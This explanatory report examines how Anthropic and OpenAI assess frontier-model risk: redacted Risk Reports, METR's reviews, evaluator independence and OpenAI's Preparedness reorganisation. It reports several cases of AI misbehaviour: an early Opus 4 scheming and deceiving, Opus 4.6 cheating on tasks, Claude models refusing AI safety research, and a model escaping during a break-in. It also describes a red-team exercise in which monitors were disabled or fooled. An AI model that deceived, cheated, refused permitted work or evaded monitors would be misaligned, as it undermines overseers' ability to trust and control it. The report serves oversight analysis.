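Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from spreading or protect people's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and give at least 200 employees the full text. The February report leaves out a whole appendix except for its heading. METR received more material than the public for its reviews of Anthropic's early 2026 reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

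In August, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but criticised part of it as more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment when it could have given a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

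The review acknowledged that a Claude model has a conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Its praise is therefore weak evidence, but its criticisms are specific and Anthropic accepted them. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating, which readers couldn't have guessed from the word "low" alone.

METR has examined the quality of several of these documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the February section on automated research, one of the text it had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes. It recommended that readers use the first. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's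 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20, more than two months after the August report. It was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's report alone.

### Delays, errors and a corrected rating

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its failures to follow its own policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic said that the risk was minimal and that staff had used the extra days to improve the tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months. The delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic's internal Capability Report had included the elicitation problem, so people with access to the report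 could learn of it before the public did.

Developers publish some documents only after making the decision those documents would help outsiders judge. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before publishing its sabotage report, which contains the full argument that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage. Anthropic had said in the system card that the report would follow the release.

System cards also contain ordinary mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April and, a day later, removed a quotation that had come from a different model. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" when the body gave it as "very low". The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, also gives the risk as "low", but this time because Anthropic had changed its assessment. Dated lists of corrections let readers distinguish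 errors from changes in assessment.

In the most serious failing, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests related to biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the usual monitoring had no logs to check.

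The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report, which rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". The company had not considered the contractor platforms. In August, it corrected the February rating to "low".

The August report also gave the results of a search of the old conversations by another Anthropic model, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that the company had probably missed other problems of the same kind.

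A better capability test would not have caught this, because the problem was in how Anthropic had set up its systems. A company-wide report is the right document for finding such problems, but the February report left out a place where tens of thousands of people were using the models.

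## Who runs the tests, company staff or outsiders?

Company staff run most of the tests that inform a launch decision. Specialist firms, non-profit evaluators and government institutes add their own, often on subjects where the company lacks expertise or where outsiders have little reason to trust its claims. Some outsiders read the company's assessment instead of testing the model, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports. These reviewers can spot a bad argument, but they rely on the company for most of the facts.

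### Who tests what

Company staff can test any version of a model, including one that is still in training. They can also move fast. OpenAI's staff needed only a few days of tests to decide they couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. Testing in-house also protects trade secrets and limits the number of people who see dangerous answers.

Biology is one of the areas where companies most often need help. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. An unofficial online digest of the system card lists them under *SecureBio*. In one, the model must work through the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Another tests whether it can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still pass gene-synthesis companies' checks on orders. Outsiders can therefore build a test that company staff then run and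 interpret.

Few people can do this work. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. It also describes a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether the model expands what someone could do with biology. The second question is much closer to the wording of companies' thresholds and harder to answer with a quiz.

OpenAI used Irregular for cybersecurity testing of Astra. METR concentrates on what models can do on their own, including long software tasks and AI research. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

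Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, test models for their governments. They don't rely on fees from companies, and they can consult officials with classified knowledge of weapons. The American body, under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release.

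Government testers sometimes see a behaviour more often than the company does. Anthropic had found that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, but didn't consider this much of an obstacle. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the refusals were especially common in AISI's tests.

OpenAI also takes advice from outsiders who don't run its tests. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, which would start with cybersecurity and later cover other dangerous capabilities. The council, which is separate from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, can influence what staff test for and which safeguards they build, but OpenAI didn't set it up to approve launches.

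### What outsiders found at three launches

Apollo gave its bluntest advice after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it even inside the company. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, and it released a later version after more training. Apollo's warning supported the decision to keep working on the model, but it is hard to say how much it added to what Anthropic already knew.

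METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, after the model's release and too late to affect the launch. Three weeks later, it submitted its text to Anthropic for approval. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its two main disagreements with the report's argument were that the alignment tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests, and that Anthropic had given little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities.

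While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Even so, the cheating made METR less confident that Anthropic's tests had found every kind of bad behaviour.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who has to sign off before launch doesn't have that evidence, and so has a weaker basis for agreeing with the company, even with the same documents.

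Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The rating stayed the same.

The review also showed how much a reviewer depends on the company's candour. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems. METR was somewhat reassured by a human check of the unscanned tasks, but the flawed experiment made it slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere.

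At the Astra launch, the outside results pointed towards a lower rating, but OpenAI kept the Critical designation. Irregular's results mattered more for showing readers where Astra still failed than for setting the rating. Outsiders also tested Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of that model among its work for the first half of the year.

Of these three sets of findings, only Apollo's included advice against releasing a model, and that advice was about a version Anthropic did not launch.

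### What METR found in the staff survey

METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6. It gives a less clear-cut account than the unanimous "no" that Anthropic had reported.

Five of the 16 had initially answered differently. Three thought the model could probably do the job within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The system card had disclosed the five original answers, but METR learned about the missing one only through private correspondence.

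The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which METR thought might lead them to give lower answers.

METR's deeper objection was that ruling out a complete replacement for researchers, as the survey was meant to do, doesn't rule out the danger. AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results, even if people still chose the direction of research.

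METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own test results and because the model had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated an important scientific field. The miscounted survey answer was a small error, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence on this question, and METR had good reason to call that evidence inadequate.

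### Working inside the company

An outsider who gets a finished report sees only what the company chose to include. METR has tried to avoid this problem by collecting evidence more directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their "raw chains of thought", the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR chose to study misalignment risk from AI agents inside the companies, and the exercise wasn't tied to the launch of any one model.

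One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the software that watches for severe misconduct. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the plans almost immediately if they had been able to read them. METR concluded that current models would find such attacks very hard to carry out. That conclusion depends on models having to write out their plans where a monitor can see them.

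Anthropic made this kind of access more regular in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators, and described early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it should let outsiders see the private material and report their conclusions.

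Under the terms Dmytro Sizov reports for InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

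Expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is harder than expertise for an embedded team to achieve, because another evaluator can't check a finding that depends on private systems and conversations.

### Can an assessor be independent?

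A month before those terms became public, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant would usually have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

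The complaint about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. The October terms don't address this difference, only a separate complaint about control over publication.

The effect of social ties is harder to judge. METR has criticised Anthropic in its reviews, calling its evidence on automated research inadequate and identifying a miscounted answer. But it accepted Anthropic's overall rating in its reviews of March, May and November 2026. It is unclear from the published reviews whether the ratings were right or whether an assessor finds it easier to criticise the evidence than to tell a company it works with that the conclusion is wrong.

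Fees create a similar problem. A firm that lives on fees from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy, because they can hire someone else next time. METR's stated practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on the companies, because it needs access to do its work. A large consultancy such as Accenture can more easily afford to lose one evaluation contract. But Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

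Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its policy also bars reviewers, and the people they report to, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. "Close" covers only family, romantic partners and people who share a home, so the looser ties that METR disclosed would not disqualify it.

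Companies' control over publication is easier to follow, because METR describes it in each review. On November 5, METR published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on high-level access, together with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report. The terms of its four 2026 reviews of Anthropic's documents were:

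| Review | Published | What the reviewers received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | March 12 | Full report, a draft internal review and answers to questions | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one minor point |
| METR on automated research, February report | May 8 | Public report, a private supplement and earlier private material | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
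| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, August report | October 20 | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
| METR on automated research, August report | November 5 | Private Risk Report and extensive other private data | Right to redact non-public information |

An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism before anyone asks them to. METR called the veto part of a pilot arrangement and said it wanted to move to an arrangement that allowed only redactions.

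The October terms removed the veto, but companies can still withhold a lot. In the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Different terms may have applied to this assessment.

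More access gave METR better evidence, but the public can see a smaller share of it. Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, which makes METR's independence more important. Keeping research secrets from competitors is still a reasonable aim, and publishing them could increase the risk.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy has provided for external review of Risk Reports since February 2026, but requires it only in rare cases. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to get at least one full review if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't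 meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

Williams and Freund objected in March that these conditions were too narrow and that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to do the reviews. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them. Anthropic's October agreements are a step in that direction.

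On April 29, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report even if neither of the usual conditions applies. It also required the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, which matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic must carry out a review that the Trust requests, covering all or part of the report, but the result can be private.

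Under the policy, reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. They assess its evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They can publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports also start late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that approval. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but hasn't promised to. For now, a review can influence the next decision more easily than the one the report explains.

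The Next Web and thezvi noted in August that the Trust had not used its power to request a review. METR still completed two reviews of parts of the August report, 67 and 83 days after publication. Anthropic seems to have arranged both voluntarily, so the 30-day target may not have applied. But Anthropic can publish a new Risk Report after three months, so a review that takes nearly that long may soon be out of date.

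In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold" for automated research. Anthropic's report had concluded that its models were below the threshold in its policy. As long as Anthropic holds that view, it has no duty to commission a review, however much it redacts. The company's own judgement about a model therefore determines whether outsiders have to check that judgement, unless the Trust steps in.

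## How has OpenAI's Preparedness team changed?

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had three heads since October 2023, none of whom held the job for more than about nine months. In the same period, OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group a larger role in running the safety framework and spread the assessment work across several teams. When the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team had had no duties under the company's framework for sixteen months.

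| Period | Head of Preparedness | The team's place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | A dedicated team that runs the tests and maintains the framework |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Governance moves to the Safety Advisory Group in early 2025 |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently vacant | Several teams share the work |
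| February to about July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI puts safety and research under one executive in July |
| From about August 2026 | None named | Leaders for three subjects report to Saachi Jain, head of safety |

### Three heads and a long vacancy

Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team. He was also an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 to advise its board. Two months later, the company moved him to research on reasoning. The Information reported that leadership described this to staff as a "bigger role within the research organization", but that a person who had seen the announcement thought the new role looked much less prominent. OpenAI didn't announce the change publicly.

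Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. Lilian Weng was another senior safety figure at the time, but the newsletter Obsolete describes her as OpenAI's safety lead rather than head of Preparedness. She left the company in November 2024.

The best evidence of when Candela stepped down is his LinkedIn post of April 14, 2025, in which he wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team "three weeks ago", or around March 24. Obsolete reported the change on April 15, so dating it by the news coverage puts it about three weeks too late. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity", but his LinkedIn profile already listed him as the former head, so an account that has him running the team after March is probably wrong. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) leaves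 him out and calls Madry the previous head.

The spokesperson also told Obsolete that, as part of a wider reorganisation, OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for two months. Agarwal was responsible for judging evaluations and deciding which protections a model needed. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities and evaluations and others on safeguards. This allowed OpenAI to continue the assessments while the top job was empty for most of a year.

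Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the vacancy on December 27, 2025. The job paid $555,000 plus equity, and Altman warned that it would be stressful. According to Rogelberg, he wanted someone who could help get advanced cyber tools to defenders but not attackers, work out how to release biological capabilities safely, and build confidence in systems that can improve themselves.

OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that an executive in charge of both areas would replace him. By mid-August, Scandinaro had left his post too, after about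 five months, to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

### The 2023 and 2025 frameworks compared

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Risks with set thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
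| Other risks | A continuing search for "unknown unknowns" | Five research categories |
| Critical in cybersecurity, by finding flaws | Working attacks "across all software projects" | Working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Duties named for a Preparedness team | Testing, forecasting, reporting and proposing changes | None |
| Main reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and the board | On capabilities and safeguards, to the advisory group |

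OpenAI said in 2025 that it had removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in how it did the work. That is hard to reconcile with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which allowed a model to be released only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards on. Staff were supposed to determine that rating by repeating the capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place.

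OpenAI rightly called this retest "flawed" when dropping it. A model trained to refuse will do badly on questions about weapons, but a user who gets around the refusals can still use its full capabilities. Since 2025, staff have had to assess each safeguard separately. The disadvantage is that OpenAI has not defined the new standard, "sufficiently minimized" risk, in a way comparable to its written definitions of "medium" for each risk.

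*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, whereas before it would not have released any model above medium risk. This comparison overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to the model with its safeguards in place. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a highly capable model if its safeguards were good enough.

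OpenAI drew more criticism for a new clause that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

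To use the clause, however, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to weaken its protections quietly. But the last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise.

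Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the update but criticised a less visible cut in testing. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models with extra training for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 version calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, and mentions extra training only for models whose weights OpenAI is going to release. If a model is available only through OpenAI's own services, testing a version that rarely refuses gives a reasonable estimate of what most users could achieve. But it may underestimate the risk from theft, since a thief with the weights could do the training that OpenAI skipped.

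OpenAI also weakened its commitments to outside audits and safety drills. The 2023 version called for independent audits of the scorecard tests and for safety drills at least once a year. Under the 2025 version, outsiders test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and suitable testing is available and feasible. OpenAI said it was giving drills a lower priority and shifting to continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

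### Persuasion and the research categories

OpenAI continued to work on persuasion after removing it from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the risk to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and to limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI would therefore address persuasion mainly through rules and by monitoring how people used its models, without having to rule out a set level of danger before launch.

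Experts disagreed about whether this was enough. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical attack. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, of the Brookings Institution and other think tanks, argued that it ignored people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments.

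The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises a stronger objection. Under the 2023 definitions, a model counted as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The post argues that society couldn't cope with such a model even if it knew in advance and tried. Campaign rules and monitoring make sense for propaganda of ordinary strength but would be a poor defence against a model like that, and OpenAI no longer has a threshold that would make it stop and check.

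The five research categories cover risks that OpenAI thought serious but not ready for thresholds:

- a model carrying out a long series of actions, without human direction, that could cause severe harm;
- a model deliberately doing badly on tests;
- a model copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown;
- a model undermining the safeguards around it;
- help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

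For each of these, staff are supposed to develop threat models and tests, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the findings call for changes. The framework also lists possible responses, such as assuming a deliberately high score for a model that might be hiding its ability. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to this list partly because it couldn't fully study them without access to classified information.

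Self-copying was the most significant risk that OpenAI demoted. In 2023, OpenAI rated a model critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past the security then in place. Either ability would have barred further development until safeguards reduced the risk. In 2025, OpenAI said the threat models for self-copying weren't mature enough for full tracking. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was different, because the models attacked another company's systems, but it made a model escaping from its developer look much less hypothetical.

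### How the Critical thresholds moved

In 2023, one way for a model to count as critical in cybersecurity was to find unknown flaws and build working attacks "across all software projects". Nobody could have tested that, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to any program the model had failed to break into. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to satisfy and to test, although OpenAI didn't define "many".

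The change mattered because Astra fully broke into only one browser and one operating system, far short of the "all" in the old wording. Under that wording, the company would have had to rely on the other, unchanged route to Critical, which was carrying out new attack strategies from a broad goal.

OpenAI didn't fully update its explanation of the cyber threshold. In 2025 it still justified the threshold by the danger of a model that could attack "all software", but it wrote that this "could" lead to catastrophe, rather than "would" as in 2023.

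The threshold for self-improvement, by contrast, rose. In 2023, a model was critical if it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. The 2025 version requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. The second measure is clear, but OpenAI calls it a "lagging" indicator, because staff could confirm it only after months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about.

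### From the team to the Safety Advisory Group

Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team's monthly report went to the board as well as to the Safety Advisory Group and leadership, so directors were supposed to receive the evidence without having to ask for it.

The 2025 version does not mention the team. It keeps the urgent review that the team could once request, but now "we" can request it, and the framework does not specify who "we" are. In 2023, the Safety Advisory Group mainly judged cases that others brought to it. Now the group and the leader of the safety organisation oversee the design of the framework and whether the company follows it. The group approves threat models, decides whether the framework applies to a model in unclear cases, and recommends longer-term investments in safety.

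Under the 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports, but it is not promised a monthly one, so it needs to know when there is something to ask about. OpenAI also promised its employees less than in 2023, when it said that reports and decisions would be visible within the company, with redactions where needed. The 2025 version mentions only a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, which employees can request. Obsolete pointed out that the framework doesn't identify the group's members.

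OpenAI also gave forecasting a smaller role in the 2025 framework. In one example from the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team predicts that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months and asks for an urgent review, which gives the company time to build protections. In August 2026, the warning came after staff had already been testing Astra for a few days. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that February, so it had only about six months between the High and Critical levels.

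### Did OpenAI disband the team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and reassigned the team's areas of work, including biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. Other outlets repeated the story. On August 18, OpenAI told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain.

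After OpenAI's denial, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) kept the original article below an update and acknowledged that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

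Neither side disputes that different leaders handle different risks or that Scandinaro has left the post. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, and therefore about how much changed in July. Engadget understood that its head's departure was the only change to the team, while the Financial Times described responsibility passing to people elsewhere in the company. Early reports also differed on whether jobs were lost. Engadget's original article referred to "staff cuts", but The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

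OpenAI's account from April 2025 makes the Financial Times's 2026 report harder to interpret. If several teams already shared the work in April 2025, some of what the newspaper described may have been more than a year old. OpenAI could also have reunited the work under Scandinaro and then divided it again.

Public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team or still runs it as a working unit. When OpenAI denied disbanding the team, it named no new head and described no staff other than subject leaders who report to the head of safety. A company could truthfully call that arrangement a team, even though a former member could reasonably say the team was gone.

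The lines of authority above the subject leaders are also unclear. OpenAI hadn't previously named Jain as the executive in charge of this work. Reports in July said an executive over both research and safety would replace the head of safety, but in August OpenAI used the title head of safety for Jain. On the same day, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* called Mia Glaese the company's "safety lead". It also stated as fact that OpenAI had dissolved Preparedness in July.

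The Next Web described the reported disbandment as part of a pattern, since OpenAI had already broken up its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. That history made the report easy to believe, but it isn't evidence of what happened to Preparedness. OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical about a week after the reported disbandment, so it could still carry out an assessment and act on it. The Next Web noted that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision. Dividing the work by subject can have advantages, but someone still has to combine the findings, and the 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for that.

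### The revision promised in August 2026

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework on the day it denied disbanding the team. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the existing framework as dating from 2023, which understates how much OpenAI changed in 2025. The problem in August was that the framework set most of its requirements for launches, while the Hugging Face break-in had happened during testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

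OpenAI said the revision would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and better reflect the abilities of future models. It intended to involve outside organisations but gave no date. The 2025 framework had promised a review at least once a year, so one was due by April 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for new legal requirements and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

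The revision wasn't ready in time for Astra, which OpenAI judged against the 2025 definition of Critical.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework by mid-November. The most recent posts on its *Safety* page around November 10 were about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a model for cybersecurity work, and protections for teenagers. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These outside groups will therefore help check the measures that the revision is supposed to cover, but they may not help write the new rules.

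Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. That is close to the scope OpenAI promised in August. But an account of current practice is easier to change than a framework, and this one doesn't replace the 2025 rules on when OpenAI has to stop.

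## Who decides under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the company's safety framework, decide together whether the risks from its models are acceptable. Staff give them evidence and criticise the assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision but usually don't vote on it. Unlike Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

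### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has six duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, handling reports of breaches, and interpreting the policy when its wording is unclear.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. In October 2024, AI Productivity reported that another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, was taking over while McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer. The 2026 versions of the policy don't name the officer, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a successor, so Kaplan probably still has the job.

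A founder has the standing to delay a launch that the chief executive wants, or to move engineers from a product to security, which a mid-level compliance manager would struggle to do. But Kaplan also has a senior role in the research that produces the models he has to judge, and a stake in their success. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Amodei and Kaplan are both co-founders, so neither can judge a launch as a disinterested outsider would.

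The policy also has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the two. Both have to approve a Risk Report, which suggests that either could hold one up.

Other staff do much of the routine work. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for a risk manager on its Responsible Scaling team in London. The manager would track anything that might make the company miss its commitments, run "fire drills" to find weak points in its procedures, and help the officer brief other executives.

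### Where the evidence comes from

The Frontier Red Team investigates what models can do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, it studies cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and builds early versions of defences. Its results help assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The team also publishes research for governments and other companies, so only part of its output feeds into launch decisions.

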